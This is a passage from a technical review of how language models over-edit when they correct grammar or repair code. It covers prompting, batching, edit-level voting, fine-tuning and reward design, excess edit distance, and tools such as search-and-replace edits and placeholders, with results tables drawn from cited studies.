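| Minimal edits, examples and list | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 | 21 |

The minimal-edit instruction removed about two-thirds of the unmatched edits, but it also reduced the share of errors the model fixed from 51% to 31%, so the model's F0.5 hardly changed. In the other six models, F0.5 rose by 1.1 to 10.9 points. Recall fell by 6 to 22 points across all seven. The instruction seems to make models edit less overall and only partly improve at distinguishing errors from the writer's choices.

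Opus scored highest when the prompt included examples and a list, but a writer who mainly worries about damage to their text might prefer the bare minimal-edit prompt, which led to 13 unmatched edits instead of 21.

Karpo and Chernodub added the list of 25 error types because "minimal" sets a goal without specifying which edits are allowed. The types come from ERRANT, so the list also gives the model the categories that the scoring program recognises. When the prompt already had examples, adding the list helped only Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other four commercial models did slightly worse.

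The list could encourage overcorrection. Its examples of errors include "speedily" for "quickly" and "ambulate" for "walk", which are rare but correct, and "color" for "colour", which it labels a spelling mistake. In one of the eight corrected sentences, Alison puts on her coat and goes to "his parents house", which the correction changes to "her parents' house". The apostrophe was missing, but she may well have been visiting someone else's parents. A model that learns from this example learns to replace a detail that may be correct with a more typical one.

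Karpo and Chernodub then used Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the prompt for each family of models. Claude examined the remaining errors, proposed one new rule at a time, and kept a rule only if the score on the development set rose. The Gemini prompt replaces the 25 types with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone. It also includes a ban on synonyms, the statement that "every unnecessary edit is a mistake", and an example that needs no correction.

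With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.32 on the BEA-2019 test, the best score so far for a model that was only prompted. Its precision was 82.3, compared with about 53 with the plain prompt. But the same prompt nearly stopped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from correcting at all. Its recall on the development set fell to 6.8 and its F0.5 to 23.6. A preservation instruction that works for one model can therefore be far too strong for another.

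### Do models edit less when they correct more sentences at once?

The best Gemini result also relied on batching, or putting several numbered sentences into one request. Karpo and Chernodub tried batches of up to 120 sentences, at first to save time and money, and found that many models edited less when given batches. These are the results for four models on the development set, with the examples and the list in the prompt.

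| Model | F0.5, 1 sentence | F0.5, 15 sentences | F0.5, 120 sentences | Sentences left unchanged, 1 → 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 48% → 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 58.4 | 56.8 | 34% → 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 37% → 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5 | 48.5 | 33.6 | 44% → 81% |

The human annotator left about a third of these sentences unchanged. Qwen3-8B left 81 percent unchanged in the largest batches, so it must have missed many errors.

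The gains at 15 sentences were only about one to two points for the three stronger models, and they may partly be due to chance because the researchers ran each configuration once. The effect also wasn't universal. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of sentences with six or more edits rose from 2.7 to 4.2 percent between the smallest and largest batches. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly less precise at 120 sentences than at one.

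Karpo and Chernodub suggest that batching sentences dilutes attention. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so with more sentences there is less for each token. They hypothesize that the model then has enough attention for obvious errors but not for stylistic changes. They didn't examine the inside of any model to test this.

Seeing many learner sentences may instead give the model a better idea of the text's normal level, or a long answer that mostly repeats its input may encourage copying. Padding a request with irrelevant text would help distinguish these explanations from dilution, because if dilution is the cause, any padding of the same length should make the model more cautious.

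The experiment also mixed unrelated sentences, so one sentence gave the model little information about what the writer of another intended. A model correcting a whole letter at once might see "Jonson" four times and leave the name unchanged for that reason, an effect this experiment couldn't measure.

### Letting eight corrections vote

Another way to reduce overcorrection is to filter a model's edits after it has made them. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, use the following procedure, which needs no training:

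1. Have one model correct the same sentence eight times, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. Use ERRANT to list the edits in each version.
3. Count how many of the eight versions contain each edit.
4. Apply the edits that reach a chosen number of votes to the original sentence, and discard the rest.

In the last step, a program inserts only the accepted edits into the user's text, so the rest, including any unusual details in it, stays exactly as typed.

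Suppose a model corrects the caterer's letter eight times, with these invented votes:

| Edit | Votes | Kept with a threshold of 7? |
|---|---|---|
| delete the second "the" | 8 | Yes |
| "recieved" → "received" | 8 | Yes |
| "ain't never" → "have never" | 7 | Yes |
| "revert" → "reply" | 4 | No |
| "Jonson" → "Johnson" | 2 | No |

Goto and colleagues assume that a grammatical error has few possible corrections, while a fluent rewrite can take many forms, which splits the vote. Their data support this, since edits with more votes were generally more precise. But a name like Jonson has one obvious wrong replacement, so votes for that replacement won't split. Voting still protects the name because the model makes the change only occasionally.

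If the model changes "Jonson" in one version out of five, the chance that at least seven of eight versions contain the change is about 1 in 12,000. If it changes "ain't never" 95 percent of the time, the edit passes this seven-of-eight threshold 94 percent of the time. Voting therefore filters out unwanted changes that the model makes occasionally, but rarely those it makes almost every time. It also rejects half of the genuine corrections that the model makes in four versions out of five.

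The researchers tested three open models on BEA-2019 and on CWEB-G, a collection of website text with few errors. They used separate development data to choose the threshold for each model on each test set.

| Model | BEA-2019 F0.5, ordinary → voting | CWEB-G precision, ordinary → voting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.5 → 64.0 | 29.4 → 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 → 63.1 | 19.8 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 → 68.7 | 36.0 → 42.0 |

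Some of the improvement came from removing text that wasn't a correction. In one case, Llama corrected a sentence and then added an invented one about an employee. A simpler method, which picks the whole version that agrees best with the others, was enough to raise Qwen3-8B's score on BEA-2019 to 66.2. But it didn't improve the other two models, so voting on separate edits has benefits beyond those of picking a whole version.

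The same Llama output changed "travelling" to "traveling", which only swaps British for American spelling. A threshold of seven votes removed that change and kept the one clear correction, "start" to "starts".

The website results are probably closer to what happens when somebody pastes in a nearly clean letter. On CWEB-G, all three models worked best when all eight versions had to agree on an edit, yet most of the remaining edits still didn't match a human correction. Precision tends to be low when a text has few errors to fix. A model that makes five unwanted edits per 1,000 words has a precision of 80 percent if it also fixes 20 errors in that many words of a learner's essay, but only 38 percent if it fixes three in the same length of web text.

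Voting also requires generating eight corrections instead of one, although Goto and colleagues found little benefit from using more than eight. Voting lowered the scores of all three models on a German test in which sentences needed many corrections. A low threshold or no vote works better for texts like that.

In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee address the opposite problem, that small fine-tuned models miss too many errors. They deliberately have a large model overcorrect so that it catches as many errors as possible, then correct its output in a second step. This could suit a learner's essay, but it would be risky for the caterer's letter unless the second step can compare each name with the original.

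### Training on sentences that need no correction

Fine-tuning can reduce overcorrection. Earlier GEC systems tended to copy their input and miss errors, so developers removed error-free sentences from the training data. Staruch and colleagues reasoned that large language models tend to overcorrect instead, so they should be trained on more error-free sentences.

They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on about 63,000 sentences by learners, each paired with its correction. They also added error-free examples by pairing each corrected sentence with itself. The model still learns to change "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat", but it also learns to leave "Alice has a cat" unchanged. The table gives the results on the BEA-2019 development set, with the share of faulty sentences in the second and final training set.

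| Training data | Faulty sentences | P | R | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| Original mixture | 69% | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| With added error-free pairs | 41% | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |

Most of the gain came from keeping the existing error-free sentences, which raised precision by eight points and lowered recall by less than two. The added pairs raised precision by another 2.4 points but lowered recall by 3.7.

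In a second experiment, Staruch and colleagues changed the training order so that the model saw all the faulty sentences in the final set first, then the error-free ones. The learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model, determined how cautious the model became in this last step. At a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, precision was 65.1 and recall 58.3. At 3 × 10⁻⁷, they were 73.5 and 50.1, which gave the best F0.5 score. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, precision reached 78.9 but recall fell to 31.8, which shows how easily this training can make a model too cautious.

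Training the larger Gemma 2 27B on the same schedule produced a BEA-2019 test score of 78.70, the best of any single fine-tuned model. However, training on error-free sentences may not teach every kind of restraint. These sentences are corrected learner prose, so the model learns to leave ordinary correct English alone. They contain little like Kwik Kroissant, and nobody has shown that this training makes a model better at keeping such a name.

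### Rewarding the words that changed

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective in *Edit-wise preference optimization for grammatical error correction* by adapting direct preference optimization to GEC, where the better and worse answers may differ by only one word. If 29 of 30 words are the same, an objective that treats every token alike gives little emphasis to the one that differs.

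Edit-wise preference optimization gives a higher weight to tokens that belong to an edit. In outline, the score of a correction y is

s(y) = Σ wₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)],

where x is the original sentence, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and wₜ is larger for edited tokens. Training raises the score of the better correction, y⁺, above that of the worse one, y⁻, by minimising

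loss = −log σ(β [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)]),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences in the score count. If every wₜ is 1, this is ordinary direct preference optimization.

Trained this way, the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 75.91 on BEA-2019 and 70.26 on CoNLL-2014. Staruch and colleagues point out that it needed far fewer training examples than most earlier systems. *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (Li and Wan, 2026) applies a similar idea to Chinese. It trains a separate reward model that gives edited tokens more weight, then uses that model for reinforcement learning. The learned rewards worked significantly better than rule-based ones.

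The table compares the best results for each approach. The recall for Gemini is worked out from its precision and F0.5.

| Model and method | BEA-2019 P | BEA-2019 R | BEA-2019 F0.5 | CoNLL-2014 F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, error-free sentences last | 82.3 | 67.0 | 78.70 | 68.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, optimised prompt | 82.3 | 66 | 78.32 | 67.08 |
| Mistral 7B, edit-wise preferences | 78.2 | 68.1 | 75.91 | 70.26 |
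| Qwen3-8B, voting | 73.8 | 53.7 | 68.7 | – |

With a good prompt, a language model now scores within 0.38 points of the best fine-tuned model on BEA-2019, which helps people who can't train their own. On CoNLL-2014, the ranking changes and the gap to the best model widens to about three points. Karpo and Chernodub acknowledge that commercial models may have been trained on some of the public GEC data.

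Fine-tuning did not solve the problem with website text. Goto and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned with edit-wise preference training. Its precision was 75.8 on the learners' essays in BEA-2019 but only 42.8 on the cleaner website text in CWEB-G, where most of its edits did not match the reference corrections.

### How far can the references be trusted?

Some edits counted as overcorrection are good corrections that the annotator happened not to make, so adding references can raise a model's score. With the same prompt and 15 sentences per request, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.5 on the development set, which has one reference, and 75.1 on the test set, which has five. The sentences differ, but both sets come from the same sources, so much of the 15-point gap is probably due to the extra references.

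Additional references can introduce unnecessary edits as well as valid alternatives. Bryant and colleagues illustrate their file format with three annotators' responses to "This are a sentence". One changes "are" to "is", another also inserts "good" before "sentence", and the third changes nothing. Because ERRANT uses the most favourable reference, a system that made both changes would get full marks even though inserting "good" is an overcorrection.

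The references also contain mistakes. Many GEC datasets put spaces around punctuation and split words like "don't", so Staruch and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to restore normal spacing in the corrected sentences. They told it to change only spaces, but it changed something else in 6 to 8 percent of the sentences. In samples of these that the researchers checked by hand, 72 to 81 percent of the changes fixed errors that the annotators had missed, and 10 to 13 percent introduced an error or failed to fix one.

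Staruch and colleagues estimate from this that at least 5 to 6 percent of the human corrections are wrong. A system's measured precision falls when it fixes an error the annotator missed. The episode was also a small, accidental test of edit fidelity, since the model was allowed to change only spaces but still corrected the text.

Researchers are trying to make the scoring fairer. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that having too few reference corrections makes systems look worse than they are, and they built an automatic judge of whether an edit is grammatical, faithful and fluent. One version agreed with human annotators 90 percent of the time. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) compares edits by similarity rather than by exact match, so "see" could earn some credit where the reference has "watch". Its metric agreed with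 human judgments better than the usual metrics did, especially for texts with many edits.

### A comma counts as much as a surname

Better references would still cover only learners' essays. The Write & Improve data excludes technical essays and text copied from websites. In the BEA-2019 test, 27 percent of the human edits concern punctuation or determiners such as "a" and "the". None of ERRANT's 25 types is for names, so a breakdown by type can't show how often a system changes a name. An annotator correcting a learner's essay would probably also change "ain't never", so a system that kept it would lose recall.

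F0.5 also penalizes every unwanted edit equally. Suppose one editor fixes both errors in the caterer's letter and adds a needless comma, while another fixes both and changes "Jonson" to "Johnson". Each has made two correct edits and one unwanted one, so each scores 0.71. The cautious editor who left "the the" in the letter scores 0.83. Some measures outside GEC instead weight each edit by the damage it does.

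The formula implies how sure a system should be before it makes an edit. An edit raises the expected score when its probability of matching the reference is greater than roughly 0.8 × F0.5. For a system that scores 0.78, the threshold is about 62 percent. In the earlier example, the odds were 5 to 1, or 83 percent, that a single "Jonson" was a typo, so a system tuned for this score should change the name, even for a caterer who considers a wrong change ten times as bad as a missed typo.

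## What does code repair show about unnecessary edits?

To judge whether a model changed too much, a researcher needs to know how little it could have changed. People disagree about that for an essay or a letter. With code, the researcher can add one small bug to a working program and ask a model to repair it. Undoing the bug is a correct repair of known size, and automatic tests can check whether the model's own repair works. A model over-edits if its repair works but changes more than the bug requires.

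For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) built 400 such tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of short Python problems with solutions and tests. They made one or two small changes to each solution, such as turning "<" into "<=" or making a loop run one time too many, and kept the faulty version only if it failed the tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the known repairs change a single token (here, a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none affects more than two lines.

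### Excess edit distance

The main measure uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Zhu and colleagues removed comments and differences in layout, then counted edits to tokens. Write C for the faulty program, G for the known repair and M for the model's repair, and let d be the distance between two programs divided by the token count of the longer one. Then

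excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

Suppose a faulty function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 0.01. A model makes the same repair and also adds a 25-token input check. Its version has 125 tokens and is 26 edits away from the faulty one, so d(M, C) is 26/125, or 0.208, and the excess is 0.208 − 0.01, or 0.198. To reach an excess of 0.5 by adding code, the model would have to more than double the function's length.

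In one task, a one-line change fixes the bug. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to check and convert the input, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both repairs pass the same five tests. Among the models that passed in all five attempts at this task, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

Three programmers checked the measure by comparing 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where a majority had a preference, they judged the repair with the smaller excess more faithful to the original in 96.9 percent of cases and easier to review in 94.8 percent. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and a valid alternative fix in 17, and could not decide about the other 4.

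### Strong models and a ten-word instruction

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model settings, often running the same model with and without reasoning. The plain request ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other version added a preservation instruction, "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows five of the settings, with the excess averaged over the repairs that passed.

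| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess | Passed, with instruction | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |

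The instruction lowered the average excess across all 50 settings from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the average pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in every setting, and the pass rate rose in 40.

The plain request may exaggerate the problem, because "complete my function" could be taken as an invitation to add things. The excess also depends on the wording of the preservation instruction. For Qwen3-14B, the standard instruction lowered the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, a request for the smallest possible patch lowered it to 0.035, and a limit of three edited lines lowered it to 0.024. The pass rate stayed between 79 and 81 percent.

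In grammatical error correction, by contrast, asking for minimal edits made models miss many real errors. The results probably differ because these programs have only one or two faults, and those faults break the program, so a cautious model is unlikely to mistake them for the author's choices. Making fewer changes also gives the model fewer chances to break something else.

Models don't seem to need large edits to repair code accurately. With the plain request, the five settings with the highest pass rates all had an excess below 0.1. But all five used Claude models, so this may reflect how one company trains its models. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which measures the share of a model's edits that the repair needed, shows a different pattern on longer bugs. GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3 against 75.8 percent), but a smaller share of its edits was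 necessary (60.9 against 77.8 percent).

### Do reasoning and size help?

Neither reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduces excess editing. With the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared, but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. With the preservation instruction, reasoning reduced the excess for Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but increased it for DeepSeek V3.2. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models generally passed more tests, but the excess rose from 0.108 to 0.127 between the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

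An example in *Adversarial Review* (2026) shows how more deliberation can make an edit larger. A model working alone added a feature to the astronomy library Astropy with a 24-line patch that passed the tests. In a second setup, a model acting as reviewer raised the case of a user calling a related function separately. The main model then wrote a 32-line patch that also covered this case, and the patch failed.

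### What do models add?

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the kinds of unnecessary changes in five leading models' working repairs. It labeled the 530 repairs that had an excess of at least 0.5, and each repair could have several labels.

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | Handling for lists and JSON data, when only one check on numeric strings was wrong |
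| Rewritten processing | 63.2% | New dictionaries and loops in place of a simple count of fruit |
| Changed output or side effects | 34.7% | One JSON array in place of one record per line |
| Extra features | 23.6% | A curve, labels, a legend and a grid on a plot |
| Fallback resources | 3.2% | A built-in list of common words to ignore |

The third kind most resembles damage to a detail that something else depends on. Another program that reads one record per line could fail when it gets an array, even though the repaired function passes its own tests. The figure for this kind is also the least certain in the table, because five models that labelled a sample of the repairs agreed only moderately about this category.

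These extreme cases make up about 6 percent of the five models' 8,195 working repairs. About half of the working repairs had an excess of 0.1 or less.

The mix of changes differs in larger projects. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two models to judge why working patches were longer than the developers' own. The models attributed the extra length to wordy code in around 60 percent of cases and to overly defensive code in only 20 to 30 percent.

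### When is a longer edit justified?

A larger patch can also contain useful work. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 18 mostly newer models on real problems from Python projects. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had. But 61 percent of the extra edits were to tests and 13 percent to documentation, which a reviewer might welcome.

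The researchers undid each block of changes separately and reran the project's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11 percent of the blocks in a model's patch were unneeded, compared with 14 percent in a developer's. Under a stricter check, which also compared how the program behaved with and without each block, developers' patches had the smaller share of unneeded blocks. Of the models' unneeded blocks that the researchers examined further, 89 percent changed what the program does, so a reviewer can't safely ignore them.

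Asking for minimal changes may also be less effective when models work on whole projects. Goel and colleagues cite *Refine After Generation* (2026) as finding that it barely helps there.

### Can a model learn to make small repairs?

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train the habit into Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They put between one and ten faults into each of 4,141 programs and compared four methods:

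- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the known repairs.
- Filtered fine-tuning had the model write eight repairs for each program, and trained it on up to three working ones with the smallest edits.
- DPO, a form of preference training, taught it to prefer the working repair with the smallest edit to the one with the largest.
- Reinforcement learning had it write 16 repairs for each program, scored them, and made the better ones more likely.

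The score in the last method was

reward = 0.1 − excess if the repair passes the tests, and −0.2 if it fails.

A repair with an excess of 0.05 therefore scores 0.05, and the earlier example with the 25-token check scores about −0.1. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a repair that fails.

The researchers tested each model on the kinds of fault it had seen in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping "any" for "all". The last column shows the change in score on a general programming test, where the untrained model got 32.6 percent.

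| Method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | General test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning overfitted the model, which learned to undo the particular faults it had seen. It did very little unnecessary editing on new faults, but this was measured only on the repairs that worked, which were a minority. Reinforcement learning generalized much better to new faults. It also roughly halved unnecessary editing on real Java bugs, from 0.114 to 0.060, although the model repaired only about 7 percent of those bugs both before and after training.

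Rewarding correctness alone gave an excess of 0.189 on new faults, almost four times the excess from the full reward. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models trained only to pass tests. As training went on, the models passed more often but changed more and more of each program.

One example is a function that should round 14.5 to 15 and −14.5 to −15 but instead returns 14 and −14. Swapping "floor" and "ceil" on two lines fixes it. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function, but its version still rounded −14.5 to −14.

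The reward in PRepair, their training method, doesn't need a known repair. The model writes a group of repairs for the same program, and the reward for a correct one is

reward = 1 − β σ((D − m) / s),

where D is the number of edited lines divided by the length of the program, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of D among the correct repairs in the group. A failed repair gets 0. The penalty applies only when enough of the group is correct, so that the model doesn't learn caution before it can fix the bug.

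In the main Python experiment, the penalty weight β was 0.05, so a correct repair always earned at least 0.95, more than a failed one, however much code it rewrote. The reward used by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, can rank a correct repair with many edits below a failed one. The milder penalty still changed how the model edited code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced a correct repair no larger than the known repair in 60.7 percent of attempts. Training for correctness alone lowered this to 47.4 percent, while PRepair raised it to 81.6 percent.

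*PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept supervised fine-tuning but doubled the weight of the tokens that the faulty and corrected programs share, so that the model learns more strongly to copy them. Edit-wise preference optimization in grammatical error correction does the opposite, giving more weight to the tokens that change. With otherwise identical training, the extra weight raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's pass rate on real Java bugs from 8.3 to 10.1 percent and cut the average edit from 111 to 81 characters. Quadrupling the weight gave worse results than doubling it on both measures.

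Even ordinary supervised fine-tuning made the edits smaller in all six of this study's comparisons, and it lowered the pass rate in only one. The training data were 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs, which are more varied than a short list of mechanical faults. The overfitting that Zhu and colleagues saw may therefore come largely from their narrow training data, and more varied examples might have avoided it.

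### From programs to prose

A program will usually crash if a model changes the name of a variable in only one place, but the caterer's letter has no tests, so changing 4.10 to 4.40 has no visible effect until Ms Jonson arrives late. Even in code, tests don't protect everything. Comments are the part of a program most like ordinary prose, and the excess distance doesn't count changes to them. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the repair only needed "break" changed to "continue", but an untrained model altered a comment that correctly explained what the code should do.

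Prose also often has no single smallest edit. *Inherent Biases in Reference based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) treats every faulty sentence as having a set of valid corrections. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) includes a test on 64 Wikipedia sentences. Even when the researchers told the model where to edit, it produced exactly the expected sentence only 9.4 percent of the time. The model's weakness may partly explain this low rate, but some of its other answers may also have been acceptable.

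Typing errors are the easiest case to carry over, because undoing them gives a known repair. The caterer's letter has 30 words, and the known repair deletes one "the" and replaces "recieved". Measured in words instead of code tokens, the distance is 2/30. A model that also changes "Jonson" to "Johnson" has an excess of 1/30, or 0.033. A model that instead ends the letter with "Please reply by Friday. None of our 217 guests has ever complained" has an excess of 0.333.

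If both versions counted as working repairs, the reward from Zhu and colleagues would be 0.067 for the version with the wrong name and −0.233 for the one with the polished ending. The polished ending would score below a failed repair, although the wrong name is arguably worse. In code, the tests would catch many small changes like the wrong name, so the distance term mainly has to discourage large edits. A reward for editing prose would need some other check on names and figures.

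The overfitting result also matters for anyone who trains an editing model on letters with planted typing errors. Unless those letters also include odd spellings that must stay, the model can earn the full reward by standardizing every odd spelling, including "Kwik Kroissant".

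## Can chosen details be protected automatically?

Instructing a model to keep unusual details, or rewarding it for this during training, makes it less likely to change "Jonson", but it can still do so when it writes out the whole letter. An ordinary program can do part of the editing or check the result. Most of the evidence on such programs comes from code, translation and privacy tools, because hardly anyone has tested them on correcting a person's text while keeping its odd details.

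### Edits in place of a full rewrite

If a model outputs only its changes, a program can apply them to the original and leave everything else exactly as typed. *GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) describes a grammar corrector built on this idea. The corrector gives every word a tag that means keep, delete, replace with a particular word, or add a particular word after it. A few other tags change a word's form, such as from plural to singular. The corrector then tags the result again, because some corrections depend on others. It needs three passes to turn "A ten years old boy go school" into "A ten-year-old boy goes to school."

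Omelianchuk and colleagues also added a fixed bonus to the probability of "keep" and set a minimum probability of error below which the corrector leaves a sentence unchanged. On CoNLL-2014, precision rose from 66.7 to 77.5 and recall fell from 49.9 to 40.2. A developer can therefore adjust these two settings so that the corrector makes fewer wrong changes, but it will also miss more errors.

The corrector has only 5,000 tags, and 3,802 of them replace a word with a specific word. *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) points out that it can't correct a misspelling unless the right word is on the list of replacements. The same limit protects some names by accident, since the corrector can't write "Johnson" if "Johnson" isn't on the list.

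Large language models can write any replacement, usually by giving a string to find and a string to put in its place. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an editor built around GPT-4 that works this way and discards an edit if the search string isn't in the draft. The caterer's letter would need only two edits, changing "the the" to "the" and "recieved" to "received". The program would keep the rest, so the model couldn't change a name by miscopying it. But "find Ms Jonson, replace with Ms Johnson" is also a valid edit, so the format doesn't protect the name if the model treats it as a mistake.

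Search strings can also be ambiguous. Suppose a longer letter mentions Friday twice and only the second mention should become Thursday. A search for "Friday" matches both, and InkSync would by default offer to change the first. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) converted known correct edits of documents and code into search-and-replace form and applied them. Only 81 to 94 percent of the resulting texts were correct, depending on the collection.

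In Liu's format, the model gives the numbers of the lines to copy and writes only the new text between them, and a program copies the lines. With the right line numbers, the program reproduced all 482 test texts. When Liu randomly shifted the numbers by at most one, only about 15 percent were correct, because a wrong number can drop or repeat a line. The format would also help little with a letter typed as one paragraph. If the whole paragraph counts as a line, the model has to write all of it again to fix a misspelling such as "recieved".

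Producing a valid edit is much easier than producing the right one. In *Causal Edit Serialization*, Robinson (2026) trained small models to insert, delete, replace and move text by pointing at positions in it. The largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote valid edits for about 91 percent of deliberately damaged passages but restored only 5 percent of them exactly.

Most comparisons of edit formats use code. In *Diff-XYZ* (2025), search-and-replace did better than the standard format for code patches, which requires the model to predict line numbers. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that repeating unchanged lines around an edit made models less accurate. Basic file tools didn't help models preserve ledgers and recipes, but those tools weren't designed for small edits. No published experiment seems to have compared how many names one model changes when it corrects the same letters by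 search-and-replace and by full rewrite.

### Hiding details behind codes

Placeholders keep the details away from the model altogether. The procedure has four steps:

1. A detector finds the names, dates and numbers.
2. A program replaces each one with a code and stores the original.
3. The model corrects the text with the codes in it.
4. The program puts the originals back.

After step 2, the caterer's message might look like this:

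> Dear Ms [NAME_1], the the tasting at [NAME_2] is on [DATE_1] at [TIME_1]. Kindly revert by [DATE_2]. We ain't never recieved a complaint from [NUMBER_1] guests.

The model can fix both errors without receiving "Jonson" or "217". But a detector treats "revert" and "ain't never" as ordinary words, so it doesn't replace them with codes, and it replaces "Kwik Kroissant" only if it classifies it as a business. A child's "aminals" in a story would also go to the model unprotected.

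The codes also hide information the model needs to correct the text. If the letter has "Johnson" three times and "Jonson" once by mistake, the model may receive two different codes and treat them as two people. It can't detect that a date doesn't match its weekday. It also can't choose between "a" and "an" before "[NUMBER_1]-guest party", because the choice depends on whether the number is 70 or 80.

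The best measurements come from privacy research on keeping personal data from an outside company. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) presents a program that replaces personal details with codes, then restores the details in the model's answer. It was tested on synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries, with two small models writing summaries and replies from the coded documents. In 760 answers in UK English, the program left only one code unrestored. The models had altered 65 codes, for example by dropping a bracket, but the program recognised and restored them all. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a stricter system that leaves an altered code unrestored so that it can't insert the wrong person's data.

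Russian was harder because names change their endings depending on their role in the sentence. With the weaker of the two models, the program restored 94.6 percent of the codes for names correctly, but about a quarter of the answers had at least one wrong name. Most failures were wrong forms of a surname, such as the plural "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov". One model also invented codes, including an "[ORG_2]" for an organisation that the document never named, so the program had no name to replace it with.

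Finding the details was a bigger problem than restoring them. The best existing detector for UK English left at least one whole name, number or other item visible in 58 percent of the documents. It did so in 38 percent of clean documents and 86 percent of those with typos and unusual number formats, so it did worst on the kind of text that people want corrected. The names it missed included short forms with a title, like "Ms Jonson". Beskorovainyi's own program missed something in only 0.2 percent of documents, but those documents came from the generator used to develop the program.

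These results don't show how well placeholders work in proofreading. Summaries and replies are new texts, and the test counted a value as restored if it appeared anywhere in the answer. An editing test would also have to check that each value was restored to its correct place.

### Forcing words into the output

Constrained decoding leaves the details visible but restricts what the model can write. The program extends several partial versions of the output at once, looks for likely ones that contain the required strings, and accepts a finished version only if it contains every string. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) notes that many services for programmers allow them to ban words, but that forcing a model to write a word is harder. Banning "Johnson" would prevent a change to that spelling, but the model could still write "Johnston".

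Even if "217" is guaranteed to appear in the edited text, its meaning can change. "We have received 217 complaints from guests" contains the number but reverses the caterer's claim. Similarly, a letter that mentions "the Jonson booking" passes a check for "Jonson" even if it opens with "Dear Ms Johnson".

Such constraints have been used longest in machine translation, because companies want their own terms in translated documents. *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints* (Hasler, de Gispert and colleagues, 2018) addresses two common faults, required terms in the wrong place and terms that appear twice. *Training Neural Machine Translation To Apply Terminology Constraints* (2019) reports that constrained decoding sometimes reworked a sentence to fit in a required term. In one German example, it did this to include "Festnahme" ("arrest") although the sentence already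 had the verb "festzunehmen" ("to arrest").

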